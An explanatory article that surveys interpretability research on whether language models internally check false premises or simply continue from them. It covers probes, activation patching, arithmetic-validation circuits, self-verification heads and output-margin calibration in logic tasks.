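# Can internal signals show whether a language model is checking a premise or just continuing from it?

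## What checking a premise would mean inside a model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token to fit the text before it, including what the user wrote. A user's question sometimes rests on a false premise, meaning that it asserts or assumes something untrue. The model can either check the premise against what it learned in training or continue as if it were true. The two often look alike in the model's output. Interpretability research, which studies the numbers inside a network as it runs, is one way to look for the difference.

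Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, use Albert Einstein's Nobel Prize in Physics to illustrate the problem. When a user asks for the year, a model answers 1921. When a question assumes that Einstein won the prize in 1920, the same model accepts 1920. (Einstein's prize was the one for 1921, though he did not receive it that year, as *The incredibly strange story of Einstein's Nobel prize* (2021) points out.) To produce such false-presupposition questions in bulk, Yuan and colleagues collected facts that Meta's Llama 2 chat models stated correctly, swapped in a wrong detail, and built a question around it. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 100% on 4,004 direct questions, because they kept only facts it had already got right, but it scored 24.3% on the versions with a false premise.

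A model checks a premise when it compares the premise with other information and the result can change its output. It continues from the premise when it produces text that fits the premise without such a comparison affecting the output. A comparison whose result never reaches the output is therefore not a check, even if an observer can read that result clearly inside the model.

### Four ways to reach the same wrong year

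Suppose a model writes a fluent paragraph about the work that earned Einstein the 1920 prize. The year is wrong, and the model may lack the fact needed to correct it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to that point. The smallest model, Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, failed to encode 85% of the facts, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98%. So when a large model makes an error about a famous prize, a missing fact is probably not the reason.

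The model may also have the fact but fail to retrieve it. The same frontier models could not directly recall 26–34% of the facts, where recall meant answering four differently worded questions correctly without writing out any reasoning first. The model does retrieve 1921 when asked directly about Einstein's prize, but this shows only that retrieval works for that wording, and the question with the false premise adds "1920". Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure to disturbed retrieval, which they trace to a small set of attention heads. If they are right, the model never compared 1920 with 1921, because it never retrieved 1921.

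A third possibility is that the model registers the conflict and answers anyway. Some evidence for this comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many recent models write before they answer. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested late-2025 models on about 13,000 claims, with wordings that ranged from neutral questions to demands for an article supporting the claim. Even with reasoning switched on, the models left 26–42% of the false claims unchallenged. The researchers read 240 failures by two of the models and found that in 57% of them, the reasoning expressed uncertainty before the model gave an answer supporting the false claim. This is weak evidence of an internal comparison, because a model can produce hedging phrases without having compared anything.

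Finally, going along with a false premise may be the right thing to do. A novelist who asks for a newspaper report from a world where Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1920 does not want a correction. The model might represent the premise as false and still be right to write the report as asked.

Uncritical acceptance means answering from a false premise that the model had the knowledge to reject. It includes cases where the model fails to retrieve that knowledge and cases where it registers the conflict but answers from the premise anyway. It excludes fiction and cases where the model lacks the knowledge. The distinction matters to anyone building a runtime monitor, which reads internal signals while the model is in use and triggers an action when they cross a threshold. A monitor that fired on every false premise would also fire on fiction.

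### The tools

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a typical small model. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Each layer adds two contributions to it: one from its attention heads, a, and one from its other block, a multi-layer perceptron, m. Yuan and colleagues set this out as a running sum. With h for the hidden state and l for the layer's number, it reads

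h_l = h_{l−1} + a_l + m_l

After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing the hidden state with that token's row of weights. The output margin is the difference between two of these scores, such as those for YES and NO.

An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, with weights that sum to 1. At the end of the Einstein question, a head might put 0.7 of its weight on "1920", 0.2 on "Einstein" and 0.1 on everything else. Most of what it adds to the hidden state would then come from the false year.

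A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a label, such as true or false, from hidden states. The usual form is

p = σ(w·h)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts that sum into a probability p. With h = (2, −1) and w = (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 2.5 and p is about 0.92. Most probes also add a constant to the sum. Training adjusts w but does not change the model. If the hidden states for true and false statements separate along the direction of w, researchers call it a truth direction.

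AUROC measures how well a score ranks cases. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If a detector gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three answers that accepted a false premise, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that did not, there are six pairs with one answer from each group. The answer that accepted the premise scores higher in five of them (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Interpreting a high AUROC still requires checking how the score was computed. Yuan and colleagues report more than 0.9 for a measure of the 13-billion-parameter model's uncertainty as a predictor of accepted false premises, but their formula sorts the sampled answers into correct and incorrect before it computes the uncertainty, so the score already contains part of what it should predict.

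Probes only read a model's internal signals, so researchers have to change a signal to find out what it does. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, for example the Einstein question with 1920 and with 1921, then copy an internal value from one run into the other and see whether the output changes. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes the usual interpretation, which is that a layer is causally important if patching it restores the original behaviour. Ablation is cruder and removes a component or a direction. Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden states to push behaviour one way. This vector is often the average difference between hidden states under two contrasting conditions.

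Patching one site at a time can miss interactions between components. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) reports that in 171 of 185 runs on three models, the predicted interaction between two sites was more than ten times as visible when both were patched together. An effect measured at one head may not hold once something else in the model changes.

### Four claims to keep apart

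Statements like "the model knows the premise is false" can mean any of these:

1. **Decodability:** an observer can read the premise's falsity from the hidden states.
2. **Use:** the model's output depends on that information.
3. **Separation:** checking and continuing run on different components.
4. **Spontaneity:** the check happens when nobody has asked for one.

Showing decodability requires a probe that works on statements it never saw in training, preferably on new topics. It also requires a control for shortcuts, because a probe can score well by memorising which words went with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard control, which assigns random labels to words and measures how well a probe learns them. If the probe learns the random labels about as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real labels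 is weak evidence about the model.

Showing that a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. The model's final choice between YES and NO depends on the hidden state only through the difference between the two rows of output weights, while a probe can use any direction that fits the labels. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 0) for true premises and (−3, 0) for false ones. A probe with w = (1, 0) separates them perfectly, but if the difference between the YES and NO rows points along (0, 1), YES and NO get equal scores in both cases. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) documents this kind of mismatch during training, when a 6.9-billion-parameter model's hidden states encode whether a subject is singular or plural before its output reflects it. Information in earlier layers can still affect the output if later layers move it into a direction that does, and an intervention is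 needed to test whether this happens.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied tiny networks that learn to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read the depth of nesting from the hidden states (the correlation was 0.67), yet ablating that direction did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking a single attention link, from a closing bracket to its partner, lowered accuracy by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4. Further interventions showed that the depth and distance signals do help direct the attention. So an ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the model ignores the information, because the information may travel by another route.

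The same gap appears with a probe for truth. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied one in Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using prompts that told the model to answer factual questions incorrectly. They split the hidden state into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained for that purpose. They then ranked the features in two ways, by how closely they align with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False margin is to them. The tops of the two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Ablating features from the overlap flipped 13–27% of the answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features from only the probe's ranking and 1% for random features. Some of this difference is expected, because the overlapping features were selected partly for their effect on the output, and on held-out statements it shrank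 to 12.2% against 8.5%. Still, most of the features that align best with this probe have little effect on the model's answers.

Hidden states can also influence a model's answer when a probe can barely read the relevant information from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this for the object count in the middle layers of image models that count objects. A failed probe therefore does not show that a model is not checking a premise.

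Showing that a model checks a premise and continues from it with separate components takes more than showing that it uses a checking signal, and it requires a test in both directions. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) describes this kind of test for recall and reasoning, where disrupting the recall circuits should impair factual retrieval but leave reasoning intact, and vice versa. For premises, damaging the checking components should stop the model from correcting false premises without making its writing less fluent, and damaging the components that carry a premise forward should leave its verdict on the premise unchanged.

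*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to separate the components a model uses for judging from those it uses for factual knowledge. The researchers traced the components that five models use to grade texts, set to zero those that served both numerical ratings and yes/no labels, and then tested factual knowledge. Because any such removal does damage, they compared it with removing equally many random components. One of the knowledge tests, CREAK, asks whether factual claims are true, which makes it the closest to premise checking. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on CREAK rose from 81.5% to 84%, while random removal lowered it to 48%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same procedure lowered it from 78.5% to 47.5%, no better than random removal. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on CREAK held up, but accuracy on clinical knowledge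 questions fell from 79% to 18%, far below the 56% left by random removal. Whether judging can be separated from factual knowledge seems to depend on the model, so finding separate components in one model doesn't show that other models have them.

Whether a check is spontaneous depends mostly on the prompt. If the prompt ends in "True or false?", a verdict in the hidden states after it shows that the model can check a premise on demand. Evidence of spontaneous checking has to come from prompts like the Einstein question, which are about something else and never mention truth. The signal must also affect the answer, so suppressing it should stop a model that would have corrected the year from doing so. A probe reading alone can't establish this, because the hidden state might hold just "Einstein" and "1920", with the comparison happening in the probe, which was trained on the right labels.

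### What behaviour suggests

Linguists use the term "accommodation" for a hearer silently accepting what a speaker takes for granted. People do this all the time, and conversation would be tedious without it. It goes wrong when the assumption is false. In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) found false presuppositions in about a quarter of the questions on a Reddit forum.

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested whether models accommodate a false assumption even when they have the relevant fact. They asked about German parties' positions on 38 political claims in two ways. Direct questions had the form "Is it true that the party favours this?". Loaded questions presupposed the opposite of the truth, as in "Did the voters discover that the party opposes it?". OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly, but rejected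 the false assumption in only 38.1% of its answers to loaded ones and accommodated it in 41.4%. Even on claims where it got all six direct answers right, the strongest evidence of knowledge this test can give, it rejected the assumption in all three attempts for only about 53% of the loaded questions. For the rest, it accommodated the assumption or gave a vague answer at least once.

The researchers suggest that the models imitate face-saving, the human habit of avoiding open contradiction so as not to embarrass the other person. GPT-4o correctly answered 89.5% of direct questions whose correct answer was yes and 63.6% of those whose correct answer was no, which fits this explanation but fits a plain bias towards "yes" equally well. Sycophancy, giving way to a user's stated view against what the model would otherwise answer, is similar, but the loaded question states no view and exerts pressure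 only through its grammar. Accommodation is a good explanation of why a system trained on human conversation might accept premises by default, but it does not show whether the model registered the conflict and accepted the premise anyway or never made the comparison.

A second line of behavioural evidence compares checking an answer with producing one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. During training, they tracked how well the models could produce a fact when asked (generation) and how well they could accept the right answer and reject a wrong one (verification). In every model family, verification developed first, and it held up better when training moved on to unrelated material. This generation-verification gap also appears in large commercial models. When asked about the final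 scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score half the time, but accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. When the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models generated the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too.

These results do not establish that models have a checking mechanism that outperforms their answering mechanism. In the Einstein case, the model answers better than it checks, since it generates 1921 without trouble and then fails to reject 1920. The verification questions ask for a verdict and the loaded question does not, so a large gap does not show whether a model would check a premise without being asked. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 became more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

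A model could also verify facts better than it generates them while using the same machinery for both. Suppose the correct year is 1921, and the model has a single stored association that gives 1922 a strength of 0.35, 1921 a strength of 0.30 and 1920 a strength of 0.02. Asked for the year, it picks the strongest and wrongly says 1922. Asked whether a given year is right, it says yes to anything above 0.1, so it correctly accepts 1921 and rejects 1920. It would also accept 1922, much as the retrained models accepted two versions of a fact. It still does better at verification than generation, but only because a yes/no question is easier to get right than an open one. Davidson and colleagues similarly note that verification is a choice between a couple of tokens, while generation has to pick the right sequence out of the whole vocabulary. They explain the gap through training, and call for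 mechanistic accounts to go with that explanation. Equal scores would not show that the machinery is shared, since two separate components can be equally accurate.

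## Arithmetic: the components that compute a sum and those that notice a wrong one

Arithmetic is the easiest setting for studying whether a model uses the same components to compute an answer and to check one. The right answer is never in dispute, small models can add single digits reliably, and a researcher can change one digit without changing the rest of the text.

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models word problems with worked solutions. In one, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more, and the solution is "5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples." The model then had to complete a sentence calling the reasoning valid or invalid. The researchers put a wrong number in the equation (5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples), in the final answer (5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 16 apples), or in both. When both were wrong, the number was the same. A model scored a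 point only if it rejected the version with the error and accepted the matching version without it, so a model that always answered "valid" would score zero.

| Model | Error in the equation | Error in the final answer | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

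The repeated error involves no harder arithmetic, but every model did far worse on it. The math-trained Qwen model fell from 99% to 3%.

### Finding the circuit

To explain these verdicts, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between components that can reproduce the behaviour without the rest of the network. Each connection, or edge, carries the output of one component into the input of a later one. These models have between 85,000 and 1.6 million edges at each token, too many to patch one by one, so the researchers estimated the effect of patching each edge:

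effect ≈ (z_error − z_correct) · ∂P/∂z

Here z is the value the edge carries, measured with and without the error in the prompt, and P is the output margin between "invalid" and "valid". The derivative ∂P/∂z measures how much the margin changes when z changes slightly. If an edge carries 2.0 with the error and 0.5 without it, and each unit adds 0.4 to the margin, the estimated effect is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A single backward pass gives the derivative for every edge, so the method takes little compute, but it assumes that the margin changes linearly with z.

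The researchers ranked the edges by the size of this estimate and added them to the circuit until it reproduced 99–101% of the full model's margin. This took between 100 and 900 edges, less than 0.1% of the total. The circuits for the two kinds of error largely overlapped. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 53 edges handled wrong final answers across all eight sentence templates, and 49 of them were also in the circuit for wrong equations. Most of the important edges were in the middle layers, at the token where the final answer appears.

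These scores come from prompts that the models had judged correctly, and a circuit can match a model's successes without explaining its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested a well-known GPT-2 circuit that identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something. The circuit recovered 96% of the model's average margin but reproduced only 15% of its wrong choices. So the near-perfect scores in *The Validation Gap* do not explain why the models miss repeated errors. The behavior of individual heads in the arithmetic circuit is better evidence on that question.

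### Heads that match digits

One attention head in layer 12 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B links each digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the equation's result when the two match. All the totals in the experiment lie between 10 and 19, so only the second digits can differ. The head links both pairs of digits when both numbers are 13, but only the first pair when one number is 13 and the other is 16. Bertolazzi and colleagues call such components consistency heads. They found them in all four models, along with heads that respond to mismatches instead.

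This explains the last column of the table. Suppose a solution contains the equation 5 + 8 = 16 and the answer that Jane has 16 apples. The head at the final 6 attends to the 6 in the equation, just as it would link the two 3s if both numbers were 13. Later layers therefore get the signal that normally goes with a correct solution, and the model classifies the reasoning as valid. To catch the error, the model would have to compare 16 with the sum of 5 and 8, but the consistency heads only compare the two 16s.

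To test whether the verdict depends on these heads, the researchers ran the models on prompts with a repeated error and gave a few consistency heads (six in Qwen2.5-1.5B) the attention patterns they show when only the equation is wrong. Accuracy on repeated errors rose substantially in all four models, so the heads influence the verdict. But the models rejected the solution because of a mismatch copied from another prompt, so the change did not make them better at checking the text they were given. The researchers also multiplied the copied patterns by 3.1 to 3.4. A head's attention weights normally sum to 1, so this signal was stronger than any the head could produce by itself.

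### The sum arrives too late

All four models always gave the correct total when they had to complete the equation themselves. The circuits for computing it lie mostly in higher layers than the circuits for detecting errors, and linear probes could reliably decode the correct total only from the higher layers. (Truth directions for arithmetic statements also emerge late.) A head in layer 12 can use only what the layers below it have computed, so the consistency heads compare the digits before 13 is available. Later layers could still compare 13 with 16, but given the low scores, they probably rarely do.

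Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by moving the late information to an early layer. When Qwen2.5-1.5B reads the 1 in the wrong result, 16, it also predicts the next digit, which should be 3. They took the layer-22 hidden state from that point and added it to layer 1 at the next token, the wrong 6. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on errors in the equation alone did not drop much. This is better evidence than the head patching because the added information comes from the model's own work on the same problem. It suggests that the model had the information it needed to reject the error but did not use it, which makes this a case of uncritical acceptance.

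The result was less clear in other models. Llama-3.2-3B improved only modestly, possibly because it reads a two-digit number as one token and so never predicts the second digit at the position of the first. Phi-3-Mini did best on repeated errors, and probes could read the total in its middle layers, which fits the explanation. But probes were also moderately accurate in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math, which did worst. The task design may also exaggerate how much models rely on matching. When only one number is wrong, the two numbers differ, so a model can solve the main task without adding anything. If the prompt contained only "5 + 8 = 16", the consistency heads would have nothing to compare, and the model might use other components.

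Researchers can use hidden states to make the comparison that these models fail to make. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained two probes on the hidden states of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as it added three-digit numbers. One probe predicted the first digit the model was about to write, and the other predicted the first digit of the correct sum. Both reached about 90% accuracy in the late layers, on a set of problems where the model got half the answers wrong. A detector predicted an error when the two probes disagreed, and most versions of it were right more than 90% of the time.

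The second probe might have been doing the addition itself. The researchers found evidence against this, since probes could read the numbers to be added almost perfectly at layer 5 but could read the correct sum only much later. They cautiously conclude that the late layers hold partial, noisy information about the sum, which the probe cleans up. When they used the detector to flag steps in a written solution and had the model redo them, the model corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without making any correct steps wrong. But the detector made the comparison, so the model itself was not doing the checking.

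### A model that checks its own attempts

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, studied a model that routinely checks its own work. They trained the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 20, 14 and 40 to make 28. The training used reinforcement learning and rewarded correct answers in the right format. The trained model writes out successive attempts, labelling each failure "(not 28)" and the success "(this works)". This rigid format let the researchers examine the hidden states just before each verdict.

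The researchers started with the late layers, where a probe could usually tell with more than 90% accuracy whether the model had reached the target. They then looked for the parts of the network that push hidden states in the direction the probe had found. Each multi-layer perceptron in this model adds up thousands of fixed vectors, weighting each by how active its neuron is. In every layer, the researchers picked the 50 vectors closest to the probe's direction for success and the 50 closest to its direction for failure. Many of the success vectors promote words such as "correct" and "yes", and many of the failure vectors promote Chinese words for "failed" or "not enough". Silencing the success vectors in the upper half of the network made "this" less likely, but the model still chose it.

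Silencing the failure vectors as well did more to stop the model from recognising its solutions, because neurons in this model output slightly negative values when inactive. An inactive failure neuron therefore adds a little of the opposite of its vector, and that opposite often points towards success.

The target number is in the prompt, so the model can check an attempt by attending back to that number. The researchers selected every head that put at least 10% of its attention on the target when the model had just reached it. This gave 33 of the model's 576 heads, and all but one were at or before layer 22 of 36. Most of the success vectors are in later layers, so these heads could activate them. The researchers calculated from the weights how strongly each head's output would activate the neurons behind the success vectors. They then disabled heads, starting with the highest score, until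 the model stopped recognising its solutions. This took only three heads, all in layer 17. With those disabled, most of the success vectors they examined fell to near zero or below, and the model labelled correct solutions as wrong and kept searching.

This is good evidence that the model uses a comparison with the target, but disabling the heads made it reject right answers, which is the opposite of uncritical acceptance. In all 300 test cases, the model had originally found and recognised a correct solution, so the experiment did not test whether the heads are needed to reject wrong answers. The model may simply write "not" when it receives no signal of a match. A few steering examples do show the model accepting wrong answers. In one, adding the probe's success direction to the hidden states made the model announce that it had solved a puzzle with target 46 after reaching 52.

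The number three also depends on how the researchers ranked the heads. Other rankings produced sets of 8, 12, 15 and 17 heads, and turning off any of these sets also stopped verification. Head 14 in layer 17 was in every set. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the heads as a necessary part of a larger circuit.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows how easily such experiments go wrong. A common way to zero a head in code acts after the network has mixed the heads' outputs. In GPT-2, this method and the correct one picked completely different sets of five important heads. Lee and colleagues avoid this error because they zero each head's own output weights. They also compared their sets with random sets of the same size, but Huang recommends controls drawn from the same layers and tested on examples that weren't used to choose the heads. For CountDown,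 that would mean disabling other heads in layer 17. Lee and colleagues also stopped adding heads once the score was perfect, so the final set's near-perfect score is partly a result of that stopping rule. Zeroing also puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, which may cause some of the damage.

The circuit was also less compact in other models. In the base model, before the CountDown training, disabling all 33 heads still disrupted verification, but disabling only the three had a weaker effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, they had to disable 351 of 1,920 heads, and even then the model often called a correct solution wrong and corrected itself a moment later.

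### Heads that emerge in reasoning training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, tracked attention heads during different kinds of reasoning training. When a model learned by imitating worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning), many new heads became active in its circuits and most stayed active. Under GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, fewer new heads became active, and they joined and left the circuits as the reward rose and fell. Similarly, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that a model kept about 68% of the heads in its original circuit for a task after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning. Both results fit the suggestion that reinforcement learning sharpened a checking mechanism CountDown's base model already had.

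Park and colleagues' results do not show that training creates heads for checking. They found the new heads by contrasting the openings of answers from reasoning models ("Okay, so I have this problem") with those from ordinary models, so some of the heads may reflect a style of writing. Removing the heads also had inconsistent effects. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, zeroing a few of them lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the seven-billion-parameter version, the same procedure raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Removing heads associated with trivia questions had a much larger effect, reducing the smaller model's score to zero.

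Training aimed directly at verification has clearer benefits for behaviour. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that such training made even small models much better at judging their own solutions and those of other models. Ordinary reasoning training may not be enough. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on a large reasoning model, reports that even advanced models that write good solutions often struggle to judge them without the right answer. LongCat's developers therefore added a verification phase to its training. Neither paper shows whether the improvement comes from a separate circuit for checking.

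### Without a number to compare

Both circuits that researchers have traced here compare one number in the text with another. The components that do this are partly separable from those that do the arithmetic. In the word problems, the two sets lie in different layers, and in CountDown, the model keeps producing attempts after it loses the ability to recognise a correct one. Neither study tested whether checking still works when the arithmetic is damaged. Matching numbers is also a weaker check than recomputing them, because it can only find disagreements within the text.

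A visible disagreement between the reasoning and the answer may have no effect when the model hasn't been told to look for mistakes. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers gave models correct reasoning steps followed by a wrong final answer, then asked for the answer to the problem. Phi-3-Mini followed the wrong answer in 47% of trials. The same model judged 89% of the pairs correctly in *The Validation Gap*, when the prompt told it to look for mistakes. The figures are not directly comparable, because the problems here were harder and Phi-3-Mini got only 33% right even when given a correct solution. Another model in the study followed the wrong answer 63% of the time. With the answer line removed, it solved 58% of the problems from the steps alone, compared with 6% from the question alone. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) calls this pattern "copy-over-recompute". It reports that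 removing a wrong number from the end of otherwise correct reasoning raised accuracy by 32 percentage points in a small Qwen model, 10 in a Llama model and 5 in a Gemma model. The models could do some of the remaining arithmetic, but the number at the end took precedence.

A premise about the world usually comes with no such number to match. A question about Einstein's 1920 prize doesn't contain the year 1921, so the model has to recall it. Lee and colleagues call checking against memory prior-based verification, as opposed to the context-based verification in CountDown. They speculate that it relies on similar regions of hidden-state space, but consider it less obvious where these would appear, and they did not test the idea.

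Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, studied checks where the prompt contains nothing to compare the answer against. They had the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 answer trivia questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct. It confirmed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. A probe on the line break just after the answer predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, while the best prediction from the model's stated confidence and other outward signs reached 0.908. A transformer processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at the line break could not depend on the later question. The model had therefore formed some evaluation of the answer before being asked for one. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, restoring the hidden state at the line break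 brought back some of the model's ability to detect errors. So the model uses this signal when it gives a verdict, but the experiment does not show that the signal would make it object to a false premise in a question that asked for something else.

Current models can still compute a limit correctly and accept a problem that violates it. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) asked 12 models to analyse steel beams and spinning disks, some loaded beyond collapse or spun beyond bursting. Anthropic's Opus 5 calculated every limit precisely in ten tests that asked only for the limits, but it rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams when asked for a full analysis. The problems left one assumption about the beam's support unstated, and differences in interpretation may have contributed to this result. When the researchers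 stated the assumption, Opus 5 still rejected only 4 of 20, and 13 of the 16 replies that accepted an impossible beam stated that the load was too high. In a further test on new designs, which asked only whether the load or speed was feasible, it rejected every impossible design and no valid ones.

The newer Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol rejected every impossible design in the main test, so not all current models fail this way. The cause of the failure may also differ from the one in the small models. When a model states the violation but still reports the problem as solved, it has already written out the result of the calculation, so it has got past the stage where Qwen2.5-1.5B failed.

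## Logic: a model that said yes 1,200 times while its hidden states held the right verdict

The small models in the word problems computed the correct total too late to compare it with the wrong one. A model can also make a comparison in time but lose the result just before it answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) report what looks like such a case. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, whether conclusions followed from premises. Half of the conclusions did not follow, but the model answered YES all 1,200 times.

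### Premises, a conclusion and one edit

The problems come from a collection made for *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025). The collection has 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 topics. In one weather problem, moisture converging over a city produces thunderclouds, thunderclouds produce heavy rain, and a cold front lowers the temperature wherever it passes. Moisture is converging over the city, and a cold front is passing the airport. It follows that heavy rain occurs and that temperatures drop at the airport.

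Villuri and colleagues paired each of 600 valid conclusions with a version altered by one edit. Most of the edits (527) reversed a statement, which here would give "temperatures do not drop at the airport". The rest replaced part of the conclusion with something else from the premises or swapped parts between its two halves. Each prompt contained the premises, a candidate conclusion, and an instruction to answer whether it followed with one word, YES or NO. Because every answer is a single word, its length and style can't reveal whether it is right.

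The model still never answered NO when the researchers swapped the order of the two options. When they negated the question, making YES the right answer for altered conclusions, the model answered NO 40 times, 32 of them on altered conclusions. Those answers lowered accuracy to 38%, but they also suggest that some information about validity was reaching the output.

A probe found much more information about the right verdict in the hidden states. The researchers trained it on hidden states from 29 of the logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. They also chose the layer without looking at the test structure. The probe therefore couldn't succeed by memorising which conclusions go with a particular argument. Its AUROC was 0.964, and it classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly. The signal was weak in the first few layers and grew through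 the middle of the network, so it probably didn't just reflect the words in the prompt.

Part of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. With the premises removed from the prompt, a probe still reached 0.817, because an altered conclusion often sounds odd by itself. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found that models mix up validity and plausibility internally. Qwen2.5-32B recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61% of those with a false one. Adding a vector for plausibility to the hidden states could flip a model's verdict on validity.

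The best evidence that the model compares conclusions with the premises comes from an extra set of conclusions altered by fixed rules. In 46 of these, the edit swapped the roles in a sentence, such as changing "the bank pays the firm" to "the firm pays the bank". Both versions sound equally natural. The probe's AUROC on these cases was much higher with the premises (0.915) than without them (0.592), though the sample is small.

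### A good ranking and a bad cutoff

To find out where the verdict was lost, Villuri and colleagues looked at the output margin, which for this task is

m = u·h

Here h is the hidden state after the last layer, and u is the row of output weights for YES minus the row for NO. If the output is restricted to these two words, the model outputs YES when m is above zero and NO when m is below zero. Unlike a probe, the margin requires no training. It also requires no intervention to show that the model uses it, because its sign determines the answer.

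The margin ranked valid conclusions above altered ones with an AUROC of 0.887. The trouble was that it was positive every time. A made-up set of six conclusions shows how both can be true:

| Conclusion | Margin m | Answer with cutoff 0 | Answer with cutoff 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 4.4 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 4.0 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 3.3 | YES | YES |
| Altered | 3.6 | YES | YES |
| Altered | 2.8 | YES | NO |
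| Altered | 2.2 | YES | NO |

The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. In the other pair, the valid conclusion has a margin of 3.3 and the invalid one has 3.6. But all six margins are above zero, so the model outputs YES every time and is right for only half of the conclusions. Raising the cutoff from zero to 3 doesn't change the ranking, but it increases accuracy to five out of six.

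The average margin in the example is 3.38 and the standard deviation (σ, the typical distance from the average) is 0.73, so the average lies 4.6σ above the cutoff. Qwen3-0.6B had the same offset. The researchers fitted a new cutoff on 29 structures and applied it to the remaining one, as they had with the probe. The new cutoff was about 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the cutoff at the median margin also gave 81%, and this requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

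*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) describes a popular fix for biased cutoffs: feed the model a meaningless input such as "N/A", see which answer it favours, and subtract that bias. Here the fix raised accuracy only to 55.9%. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) had seen it fail on similar tasks, and in *Batch Calibration* they offer a likely reason. When both the question and the answer are "N/A", the model can treat one as following from the other, so the input isn't neutral. They instead estimate the bias from a batch of real inputs, which is similar to using the median.

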